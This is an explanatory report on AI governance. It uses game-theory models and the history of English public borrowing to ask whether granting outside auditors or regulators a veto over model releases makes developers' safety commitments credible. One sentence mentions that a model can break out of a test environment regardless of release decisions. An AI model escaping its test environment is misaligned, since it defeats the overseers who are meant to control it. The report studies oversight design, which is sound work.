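# Whether giving outside auditors or regulators a veto makes an AI developer's safety commitments more credible

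## The parties, the rights and the game

An AI developer's safety commitment is a promise about a model it has not yet released, and sometimes has not yet trained. For example, the company may promise to test the model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if the tests go badly. Usually the same company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. One proposed remedy is to let an outside auditor or a government regulator veto that decision. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help analyze whether a veto makes the promise more credible and whether the company gains or loses by agreeing to it.

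The question became practical in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The announced terms covered what the evaluators could see and report, but gave them no power to halt a release. People disagreed about how much of a check this was. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI kept the final say over much of what its assessors could investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement but thought it fell short of what the company had pledged.

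This report refers to three parties. The developer is the company that builds an AI model and decides whether to train, use or release it. The veto holder is the auditor, regulator or other outside party that can block one of those decisions. The partner is anyone whose cooperation the developer needs and who will cooperate only if they believe its safety promise, such as a bank that might run its payments on the model, an investor, a researcher with a job offer, or a government deciding how heavily to regulate. One body can fill two of these roles, such as a government that both buys a model and licenses it.

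The partner cannot check the developer's safety claims for itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more openness alone would not solve this, because many of the facts that bear on safety are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. They want independent experts with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. This is an auditor's ordinary job and does not require a veto. They also report that, at the start of 2026, a developer that let assessors in could still substantially influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what was published.

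### What an outsider may do

An outside party can hold quite different rights, and public argument often runs them together. From weakest to strongest:

- Advice is the right to tell the developer what one thinks, which the developer may then ignore. Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of AI models, is mostly in this position at OpenAI: according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it writes its findings primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.
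- Access is the right to see what outsiders normally cannot, such as unreleased models, training records and staff. Anthropic, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), said that embedded evaluators, the first of them from the consulting firm Accenture, would have access comparable to an employee's.
- A publication right is the power to publish findings without the developer's consent, but not to block anything. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, has a good part of it: OpenAI may ask for the redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
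- A challenge right is the power to force a check of the developer's claim, with consequences for whoever turns out to be wrong. A bill that Anthropic has been promoting comes near it, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*: an evaluator who saw a grave danger would have to alert the US Department of Commerce within 72 hours, and the department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who could halt the release. A full challenge right would add a cost for an accuser who was mistaken.
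- A package veto is the power to accept or reject a proposal only as a whole. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included one in his outline of possible legislation of 30 November 2026, under which, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the government could block models that it deemed unsafe after independent testing.
- An item veto is the power to strike single parts of a proposal and let the rest stand. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives something like an example: the White House ordered Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, which left the access that Anthropic had already given in place.

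The ranking is based on what the holder can force on an unwilling developer, not on the effect in practice. An evaluator whose reports every large customer reads may restrain a developer more than a regulator that never dares to use its veto.

Rights also come in degrees. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of the autumn's criticism was about how much access assessors had. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Time can also be limited. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models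 for biological dangers, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. A voluntary industry standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

### A game with two moves

In a sequential game, the players move one after another, and in the simplest kind each player knows all the earlier moves. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. A hypothetical loan shows how such a game works. A lender decides whether to lend a firm 10. If it does, the firm turns the 10 into 13, then decides whether to repay 11 or keep everything.

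| Outcome | Lender's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 0 | 0 |
| Loan, and the firm repays | 1 | 2 |
| Loan, the firm keeps the money, no court exists | −10 | 13 |
| Loan, the firm keeps the money, the lender sues | −1 | 0 |

Backward induction means solving such a game from the last move to the first, assuming that each player picks what is then best for itself. Suppose first that there is no court. The firm moves last and keeps the money, because keeping it yields 13 and repaying yields 2. The lender foresees this and refuses the loan, because lending would yield −10 and refusing yields 0. Both end up with nothing, although both would have been better off with a loan that was repaid.

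A promise to repay, even a sincere one, does not help the firm, because it changes none of the payoffs the firm will face later. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, states that if a promise is valuable to the person making it only because of what it gets someone else to do, there is no general reason to expect that person to keep it once the other has acted. The temptation is the amount the promiser would gain by breaking its word at that point. For the firm, it is 13 − 2 = 11.

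If the lender can sue, a court takes the 13 from a defaulting firm, legal costs use up 4, and the lender recovers 9 of the 10 it lent. The lender would rather lose 1 than 10, so the firm can count on a lawsuit if it does not pay. At its last move, the firm now gets 2 if it repays and 0 if it defaults, so it repays. The lender can work this out in advance, so it lends.

Game theorists call this solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame is, roughly, what remains of a game from some decision onwards. A set of plans, one for each player, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if in every subgame, including those that the players never reach, no player could do better by changing its own plan alone. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, this condition has to hold only for the game as a whole, so some Nash equilibria include plans that nobody would carry out. In the game with the court, suppose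 that the firm plans to keep the money and the lender plans to refuse. This is a Nash equilibrium. The lender can't do better by changing its plan, because it would lose 1 by lending, and the firm can't do better by changing its own, because no loan ever arrives. But it isn't subgame-perfect, because if the lender did hand over the money, the firm would get 2 by repaying and 0 by keeping it, and so would repay.

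The good result depends heavily on the lawsuit being likely to succeed. If the firm expects to lose everything in court with probability p, and to keep it all otherwise, default is worth 13(1 − p) on average. Repaying is worth 2, so it is better only if p is above 11/13, or about 85%. A firm with less to gain from default would keep its word even if the lawsuit were less likely to succeed. The calculation also assumes that both sides know all these numbers and trust each other to reason from them, which is often in doubt with AI models.

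### How losing an option can help

In the game with the court, the firm earns 2 because it can be sued, even though nobody sues it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same observation about companies in general in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right looks like a liability once a suit arrives, but before then it lets the company borrow and sign contracts with people it might damage. A credible commitment is a promise of this sort, one that others expect the promiser to keep because the promiser could not break it or would not gain by breaking it.

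Schelling's wider claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a house buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but he would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves nothing, because the seller knows he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party by which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

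He gains at the seller's expense, however, whereas the firm that accepts liability makes the lender better off too. A developer that grants a veto to win over customers or investors is in the firm's position. Under the veto, the developer can no longer release a blocked model, or can do so only by an override, which means acting against the veto or withdrawing the veto right. An override lowers the developer's payoff. A challenge right leaves the developer free to release the model but lowers its payoff from doing so.

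Schelling also described how such devices fail, and several of these failures apply to vetoes. The seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so the commitment holds only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to give way. An auditor who wants the developer's business next year has such a reason. Schelling also thought that a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgement when the time comes to carry it out, since both sides may by then prefer to overlook the breach. Where nobody can observe what matters, the parties may have to base their bargain on something they can observe. It is hard to hold a company to a promise to release only "safe" models, and much easier to hold it to a promise to release nothing before a named evaluator has completed a named set of tests, although passing the tests does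 not guarantee that a model is safe.

Reputation can also make a commitment credible, without an outsider's veto, as Myerson shows with a small example. Two players could each gain 20 by exploiting the other today, but they will meet again tomorrow and can then settle into either a good relationship, worth 50 to each, or a bad one, worth 20. If both expect exploitation today to lead to the bad relationship, a player who exploits the other gains 20 today but loses 30 tomorrow. Both therefore behave well as long as tomorrow's payoffs count for more than two thirds as much as today's. A developer that expects to sell models for many years may keep its promises for this reason alone. The case for a veto is strongest where reputation is not enough, because the temptation to break a promise is very large or because the company thinks a single release could decide the race.

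Schelling warned that two sides that both commit can lock each other into a stalemate neither wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong when AI systems interact. It lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers, along with the gains lost when nobody can commit.

### Three yardsticks

Someone who asks whether a veto "works" may be asking about the developer's payoff, the believability of its promise, or actual safety. The payoff includes revenue, legal exposure and whatever weight the company itself puts on not causing harm. Believability is the probability the partner assigns to the developer keeping its promise. Actual safety depends on how much harm the model does. A veto can improve one of these and worsen another.

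If an auditor approves everything and customers do not know this, their trust and the developer's revenue rise, while the models remain as dangerous as before and reach more people. The auditor's error is the missed hazard, the approval of a model it should have blocked, and it may harm the public well before it harms the developer. If a regulator is so cautious that it blocks nearly every model, hardly anyone doubts that dangerous models will be withheld, and safety probably improves, but the developer has given up its business by granting the veto. Much of its loss comes from false blocks, which are vetoes of models that were safe enough to release.

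Using a veto can make things less safe. If a developer wants to replace a flawed model with a better guarded one and the regulator blocks the replacement, the flawed model stays in use. The effect of a veto on safety therefore depends largely on the fallback, the outcome that holds if the veto is used, which is sometimes more dangerous than what the developer proposed.

A developer may also fully intend to keep its promise but be unable to. When Anthropic announced its plan for outside evaluators in September 2026, the US congressman Ted Lieu replied, in a message quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), that access would have "limited effect" if the company could not control its models, and he asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn them off. A veto over release would not meet his objection, because it blocks a company's decision to release a model, and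 a model can break out of a test environment without any such decision.

A partner that understands the developer's incentives may also misjudge the model, because a veto holder can judge no better than its tests allow. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often don't accurately predict how AI systems will behave in the real world. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance that an audit could give, and they think the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

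## How a veto can make a safety promise believable

Suppose an AI developer wants a bank to run its payments on the developer's next model. The bank would have to start rebuilding its systems before anyone has tested the model, so it has to rely on the developer's promise not to release an unsafe model. A small game with hypothetical numbers can show when a veto would change the bank's decision and what the developer would lose by granting it.

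### The release game

The moves come in this order:

1. The developer grants an outside auditor a veto over the release, or doesn't.
2. The bank cooperates or refuses.
3. The developer finishes the model and tests it. The model proves unsafe with probability 0.3.
4. The developer releases the model or holds it. If the auditor has a veto, it can block the release.

| Outcome | Developer's payoff | Bank's payoff |
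|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses | 0 | 0 |
| The bank cooperates, and the model stays unreleased | 0 | 0 |
| The bank cooperates, and a safe model comes out | 10 | 6 |
| The bank cooperates, and an unsafe model comes out | 4 | −20 |

The developer still earns 4 from an unsafe model, because it collects fees before the faults show and most of the damage falls on the bank.

Without a veto, the developer decides last. It gets 10 or 4 from releasing, depending on the test results, and 0 from holding, so it releases either way. The bank can foresee this and expects 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 20 = −1.8 from cooperating, so it refuses, and the developer gets 0.

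Now suppose that the auditor has a veto, blocks every unsafe model and never blocks a safe one. The bank expects 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and cooperates. The developer expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 with the veto and 0 without it, so it grants the veto at the first move.

The veto takes away only the option of releasing an unsafe model. Without it, the bank would not have cooperated. The developer may still feel that the veto lowers its expected payoff by 1.2, because it could have expected 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 if the bank had trusted it without one. With the veto, the bank can cooperate even if it doesn't think the developer is honest, as long as it believes that the auditor will block an unsafe model and that the block will hold.

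### When the developer can do without one

If the model is unsafe with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the bank expects 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4 from cooperating without a veto, so it cooperates. The developer then expects 9.4 without a veto and 9.0 with one, so it won't grant one. The difference of 0.4 is its expected earnings from unsafe releases. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, the bank is indifferent when 6(1 − p) = 20p, which gives p = 6/26, or about 0.23. Below that probability, the developer doesn't need to grant a veto to get the bank to cooperate.

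The bank would still like a veto. At a risk of 0.1, a veto raises the bank's payoff by 2, from 3.4 to 5.4, and lowers the developer's by only 0.4. If the two can renegotiate the price, the bank could pay 1 more for a model subject to a veto, and both would be better off. But other people whom an unsafe model might harm have no part in this negotiation. If they stand to lose a lot, a government may have good reason to impose a veto that no developer would offer voluntarily.

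The bank acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If the true risk is 0.1 but the bank believes it is 0.3, the developer gets nothing without a veto and 9.0 with one. If the true risk is 0.3 but the bank believes it is 0.1, the bank cooperates without a veto, expecting to gain 3.4, and loses 1.8 on average.

A veto is also redundant if the developer would hold an unsafe model anyway. Suppose that lawsuits, departing staff and a bad conscience would reduce its payoff from releasing one by 5, from 4 to −1. It would then hold unsafe models even without a veto, so the expected payoffs are 7 for the developer and 4.2 for the bank either way.

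This works only if the bank knows that the developer is careful. Suppose the bank assigns probability q to the developer being careful, meaning that it would hold an unsafe model, and otherwise expects it to release everything. Without a veto, the bank's expected payoff from cooperating is 4.2 − 6(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.3. If q is below 0.3, a careful developer gets 0 without a veto and 7 with one, even though the auditor would never block a model the developer wanted to release.

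Careful developers lose nothing by granting an accurate veto, but a careless developer whom the bank would have trusted anyway loses 1.2. If careful developers usually grant vetoes, the bank may reasonably take a refusal as a sign of carelessness. Careless developers would then have to grant vetoes too, or lose the bank.

### An auditor that makes mistakes

Real auditors make both kinds of error. Let a be the share of safe models the auditor blocks, and b the share of unsafe models it passes. At a risk of 0.3, the bank's expected payoff from cooperating is 4.2(1 − a) − 6b, so it cooperates only if 4.2(1 − a) is at least 6b. If it does cooperate, the developer's expected payoff is 7(1 − a) + 1.2b.

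| Auditor | a | b | Bank's expected payoff from cooperating | Does the bank cooperate? | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 4.20 | Yes | 7.00 |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.82 | Yes | 4.92 |
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.19 | Yes | 7.01 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.90 | No | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 1 | −1.80 | No | 0 |

An auditor that approves everything leaves the bank in the same position as having no veto. The coin-tosser blocks half of all models but doesn't earn the bank's trust either. If an auditor approves a share r of models regardless of their safety, the bank's expected payoff is −1.8r, which is negative however few models the auditor approves. So strictness alone doesn't make the promise believable. The auditor has to approve safe models at least 1.43 times (6/4.2) as often as unsafe ones.

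The bank prefers the cautious auditor to the lenient one, and the developer prefers the lenient one by a wide margin. The developer would do best with the most lenient auditor that the bank still accepts. An auditor that never blocks a safe model and misses just under 70% of the unsafe ones gives the developer nearly 7.84, more than an accurate auditor would, and leaves the bank with almost nothing. The bank therefore has good reason to want a say in who holds the veto, regardless of what the auditor gains by blocking or approving.

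A believable veto can also make the world less safe. With the lenient auditor, 9 of every 100 models are unsafe and still released. If the bank had refused, and its refusal had kept the model out of use, no unsafe models would have been released.

All of this assumes the bank knows the auditor's error rates. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users can't tell good regulators from bad ones. In their model, users choose whether to adopt an AI system, companies choose whether to build it safely, and regulators choose whether to do their job or cut corners. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate their best move. Careful regulation costs money, but careful and careless regulators earn the same when users adopt the system, so the careless ones spread. Careless regulators never punish unsafe companies, so however severe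 the official punishment is, the model can't settle into a state where companies build safely and users trust them.

The result changed when the researchers let users see each regulator's reputation and stay away if it was bad. Effective regulation then emerged, followed by safe development and trust, as long as regulating didn't cost too much. A developer that wants to gain from a veto therefore has reason to choose an auditor whose past decisions outsiders can inspect. Without such a record, the bank has to guess how accurate the auditor is. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the auditor is accurate and an 80% chance that it approves everything, it should treat b as 0.8, and it will refuse.

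### The conditions in general

The developer receives G from a safe release and T, its temptation, from an unsafe one. The partner gains g from a safe release and loses L from an unsafe one. In the example, G is 10, T is 4, g is 6 and L is 20.

| Case | Condition | Effect on the developer of granting a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | T is below 0, and the partner knows it | None if the auditor is accurate; otherwise it loses safe releases |
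| Unneeded | T is above 0, but p is at most g/(g + L) | If the partner still cooperates, it loses (1 − b)pT + a(1 − p)G |
| Valuable | T is above 0, p is above g/(g + L), and (1 − a)(1 − p)g is at least bpL | It gains (1 − a)(1 − p)G + bpT |

A veto is valuable to the developer when the developer would be tempted to release an unsafe model, the partner thinks the risk is too high to accept on trust, and the auditor is good enough to change the partner's mind. The cost of the audit reduces this value. The veto also has to be binding. If the developer can override it at a cost below T, it will do so whenever the model is unsafe, and the partner will foresee this.

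False blocks can easily account for most of the developer's loss from a veto. When the risk is 0.1, the developer loses 0.4 from an accurate veto and another 0.45 from a false-block rate of only 5%.

The auditor has to catch a larger share of unsafe models when an unsafe release would cost more. Suppose an unsafe release would cost the bank 200 instead of 20, with the risk still at 0.3. Even an auditor that never blocks a safe model must now catch at least 93% of the unsafe ones, up from 30%. Vetoes are therefore hardest to make credible for the most dangerous models, which are the ones people most want them for.

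These results also depend on the players reasoning backwards correctly. In *Game Manipulators*, Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023) simulated players who learn by choosing an action more often after it has worked well, in games that someone had altered with binding offers. The players learned to avoid plainly bad actions but did not always reach the subgame-perfect equilibrium. A bank that has never dealt with a veto might likewise keep refusing for a while even though it would gain by accepting. Learning how real people and institutions behave requires experiments and historical evidence.

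### Why the developer's own plan changes

Before the bank decides, the developer's best plan is to hold back unsafe models, because that would persuade the bank to commit and is worth 7. Once the bank has committed, the developer does better by releasing everything, which is worth 8.2. The bank expects this, so it doesn't commit and the developer gets 0. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but the planner would abandon it when the time came.

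The classic account is *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), which is about governments. They call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and that the government will choose its later policies in the same way. They show that such policies generally lead to worse results than a rule the government cannot abandon.

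Their proof for two periods is short. People make decisions x₁ and x₂, and the government sets policies π₁ and π₂. Let S be the measure of how well things turn out for society, and let the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions depend on policy and on their earlier decisions. To find the best π₂ in advance, the government has to include this term in its calculation:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

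The first factor is how much tomorrow's policy affects today's decisions, because people foresee it. The second is how much those decisions matter, both directly and through what people do later. By tomorrow, x₁ is already fixed, so a government that chooses its policy then leaves the term out. Its choice is still the best one only if the term is zero. In the release game, π₂ corresponds to the developer's policy on releasing models, and x₁ to the bank's decision whether to cooperate. The policy determines that decision, and the developer's whole payoff depends on it.

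*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) gives a tax example that resembles the bank's position. People decide this year how much to save, and next year the government taxes both savings and wages. The government would like to promise a moderate tax on savings. But once people have saved, taxing their savings can no longer discourage them from saving, so the government takes all the income from savings before it taxes wages. People expect this and save nothing. The government then has to raise all its money from wages, and everyone is worse off than under the moderate tax.

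The government in this example wants exactly what its citizens want, and it isn't shortsighted. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later decision makers take account of what people had earlier expected of them. The developer's position is worse, because its interests conflict with the bank's when a model is unsafe. A veto can provide that mechanism in both cases.

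Kydland and Prescott favoured rules, but a simple rule can't respond to events that nobody foresaw. The Academy describes how this problem led later economists to propose institutions instead, such as an independent central bank. In the release game, the rules "release everything" and "release nothing" both leave the developer with 0. The developer needs a rule that depends on whether the model is safe, so somebody has to judge whether it is. If a test could settle that beyond dispute, a contract enforceable in court would work as well as a veto. Kydland and Prescott also saw merit in a delay between changing a policy and putting it into effect. A similar delay for a veto would let a developer withdraw it only with long notice, so the developer couldn't escape the veto after seeing a bad test result.

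In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used backward induction to work out how a laboratory should release a model that can find security holes in software. They conclude that it should give the model to defenders first, so that they can repair their systems while attackers still have to use the previous generation. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. But the paper assumes, without explaining why, that the laboratory will keep to whatever waiting period it announces. Delay costs the laboratory money, and if a rival launched a similar product, the laboratory might well want to cut the period short. Giving an outside auditor or regulator a veto over early release is one way to justify the assumption.

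### Whether reputation or fines would be enough

One objection is that companies keep most of their promises without anyone holding a veto, because they want to go on doing business and courts can punish them.

Reputation can make a safety promise believable. Suppose the developer and the bank play the release game again with every new model, and the bank stops cooperating for good after one unsafe release. Let δ be the weight the developer gives to the next release compared with the current one. By holding back an unsafe model now, the developer gives up 4 and keeps a stream of future releases worth 7δ/(1 − δ). It keeps its promise if δ is at least 4/11, or about 0.36. Nearly any company that expects to stay in business would meet that condition.

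The condition becomes stricter if the bank often fails to notice unsafe releases. If it discovers only one in ten, δ has to be at least 0.85. If the bank always notices but the temptation is 100 instead of 4, δ has to be at least 0.93. If both sides know which release will be the last, the bank refuses at every release. The developer has no reputation to protect at the last release, so the bank refuses then. That leaves the developer with nothing to protect at the release before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first. A developer that expects one coming model to decide the race is close to this situation.

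Users also have to keep checking. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings between users and AI developers in which users pay for each check. If users check every time and leave after the first bad experience, an unsafe developer earns money in only one round. Over ten rounds, building safely is then more profitable even without a fine, unless it costs more than nine tenths of the developer's revenue. But once developers are behaving well, users who skip the checks do better than those who pay for them. If all users stop checking, only a fine can deter unsafe development, and it has to exceed the extra cost of building safely. The model produced safe and widely used AI when fines were that large and users could still afford to check occasionally.

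A fine can deter a harmful release even if it is smaller than the harm. In the release game, a fine of just over 4, if it were certain, would stop the developer from releasing a model that would cost the bank 20. If the developer expected to escape the fine three times out of four, it would have to exceed 16. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a study of companies racing to build AI, finds that punishing all risk-taking can produce bad results, but that letting companies choose whether to make binding pledges, and punishing only those that break them, worked in every short race it considered. So where a breach is easy to detect and the company can pay, a fine for breaking a promise can replace a veto and avoid false blocks.

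Fines can fail to deter a company when an accident could do more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a release would earn a company $4 billion and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company has only $100 billion in assets, a court can't take more than that, so its expected liability is $1 billion and it goes ahead. Doubling the fine changes nothing, because the company couldn't pay the original one. Liability would deter the company only if its assets exceeded $400 billion. The loss of its reputation adds little deterrence, since a bankrupt company has no future business to lose.

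Lawyers call a party judgment proof if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects the care that people and companies take. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether AI developers were in this position. He tested whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while many start-ups probably could not. His figures are from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown enormously since.

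Trout concluded that other pressures, including the race for market share, probably distort developers' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay does. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He may be right about $20 billion, but that is the limit of the insurance market, and an AI disaster could do far more damage. His point about the race also strengthens the case for a veto. A race makes breaking a safety promise more tempting, so the fine needed to outweigh the temptation grows and may exceed what the company can pay.

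A veto works even against a company with no assets, since it stops the release before any harm occurs. But its effectiveness depends on what the auditor knows. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between rules imposed beforehand and liability afterwards on four factors: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. With the $1 trillion accident, an auditor that recognised the 1% chance would block the release, which no fine could achieve. But an auditor that had never considered that kind of accident would approve the model, and then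 only the prospect of liability would give the company a reason to look for the danger.

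## Evidence from public debt, central banks and sellers' guarantees

The release game predicts that more people will deal with a developer once it has given up the power to break its word. Outside vetoes over AI models are too new to test this prediction. But kings, governments and sellers have made similar concessions, and economists have studied what they got in return.

### The English Crown and its lenders

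In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest but demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8% without the lenders' agreement, and it did not repay them until 1628. The lenders had little choice, since the Crown raised most of its loans by threats. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million that he owed.

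North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that war explains why the hope of borrowing again did not stop such rulers from breaking their promises to lenders. A king who may lose his throne next year cares little about his credit in ten years, and war is also when he most needs cash. In terms of the release game, war lowers δ and increases the temptation at the same time.

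In their account, this changed after 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II. Parliament gained the right to veto and audit the Crown's spending, and re-established its sole right to raise new taxes. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, or dismiss judges who ruled against it. In return, William got enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. The Crown was in the AI developer's position, Parliament held the veto, and the lenders were the partner whose trust the Crown needed.

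North and Weingast measured the effect by how much the government could borrow, and at what rate:

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, short-term loans only |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8–14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6–8% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3–4% |
| 1740 | £47.4 million | 3% |

Prices in 1720 were close to their 1688 level, so inflation doesn't account for the growth in debt. The war explains why the government wanted more money, but heavier borrowing should have raised interest rates. Rates fell instead, and North and Weingast conclude that lenders thought a government default had become considerably less likely.

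Other economic historians doubt that the veto made loans cheaper. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that investors don't reward this kind of reform in the short run.

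Interest rates had also been falling before Parliament gained its new powers. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman, 2022) calculates the interest the City of London's government paid its lenders between 1638 and 1683. It finds that London rates fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century, in parallel with Amsterdam's, and attributes part of the fall to a growing market in which lenders could resell their loans. The 3% loans of the 1730s are therefore weak evidence for the veto, since a decline that began earlier and ran across Europe could have produced them anyway. But that decline doesn't explain why the national government could suddenly borrow so much in the 1690s.

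Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, thinks the amount lent is a better measure than the interest rate. Lenders who distrust a king mostly lend him less rather than charge him more, because a higher rate gives him more to gain by defaulting. There is also no interest rate to observe when nobody will lend. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. By Sussman and Yafeh's own figures, the rate on this new kind of debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699.

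The date matters because, on Cox's reading, William conceded Parliament's control over new borrowing only in 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and some of his tax revenues were about to expire. Parliament had begun to grant taxes for months or a few years at a time, whereas earlier kings had received most of their tax revenue for life. Cox estimates that the revenue Parliament could cut off, discounted for the wait until it could do so, was worth about 7% of James II's annual income and 69% of William and Mary's. Overriding Parliament therefore became very expensive for the Crown. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it needed a licence that lapsed unless the veto holder renewed it.

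North and Weingast describe a veto over default, but Cox argues that no such veto is possible when the taxes set aside for a loan bring in too little, because somebody then has to agree to new taxes, and either the Crown or Parliament can cause a default by refusing. Parliament's veto could only stop the Crown from taking on debts in the first place. Similarly, a veto over AI releases can keep a model off the market but can't make the developer repair or withdraw one already in use.

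### Who held the veto

Parliament's veto would not have reassured lenders if Parliament had wanted to default. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, points out that most members were landowners, who could have gained from a default because it would have allowed lower land taxes. The financiers who lent to the government held only 10–15% of seats in the House of Commons.

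He argues that lenders were safe only because they belonged to the Whig party. Whig landowners voted to repay the debt, and even to raise the land tax, in exchange for the lenders' support on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession. The rival Tories disliked both the debt and the land tax that serviced it.

In 1710 the Tories took over the government and won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay higher interest on its long-term loans. The next year it forced creditors to exchange short-term navy debts, which it was struggling to service, for shares in the new South Sea Company. Parliament still had all the powers it had gained after 1688. England had been at war since 1702, so war alone can't explain why rates rose in 1710.

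The fall in rates after the Whigs returned in 1715 is harder to interpret, because the war had just ended. Stasavage tried to separate these influences statistically, using loans from 1690 to 1730 and controlling for the amount borrowed, inflation and a general downward trend. Whig control of Parliament was still associated with lower rates, although the sample was small. Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, found that the changing size of the Whig majority explained the government's credibility better than a single break in 1715 or political stability did. On this account, the constitutional changes may have started the improvement, but it became secure only when the lenders' allies controlled every body that could block a decision.

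France came close to giving a veto to people who would have used it against the state's lenders. In 1715, with the treasury in crisis, the duc de Saint-Simon urged Louis XV's Regent to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met for a century. Saint-Simon expected the assembly to choose default over new taxes, because most of its members would come from the provinces, while most of the Crown's creditors were Parisian financiers. The Regent defaulted without summoning it. An AI developer's customers would have similar reason to worry if a veto were held by a government that wanted its country's models released first.

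The French also tried to copy the Bank of England. The English bank handled a growing share of payments to the government, so it could stop the money if the government defaulted, and nobody could take away its privileges without the agreement of the Crown, the Lords and the Commons. The Scottish financier John Law set up a French national bank in 1716, but the Regent could close it whenever he liked. Law printed far too many banknotes, probably in part to keep the Regent's favour, and prices in Paris rose by 70% between August 1719 and September 1720. An auditor whom the developer can dismiss is in a similar position to Law, because it has a reason to keep the developer's favour.

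### A banker stricter than the government

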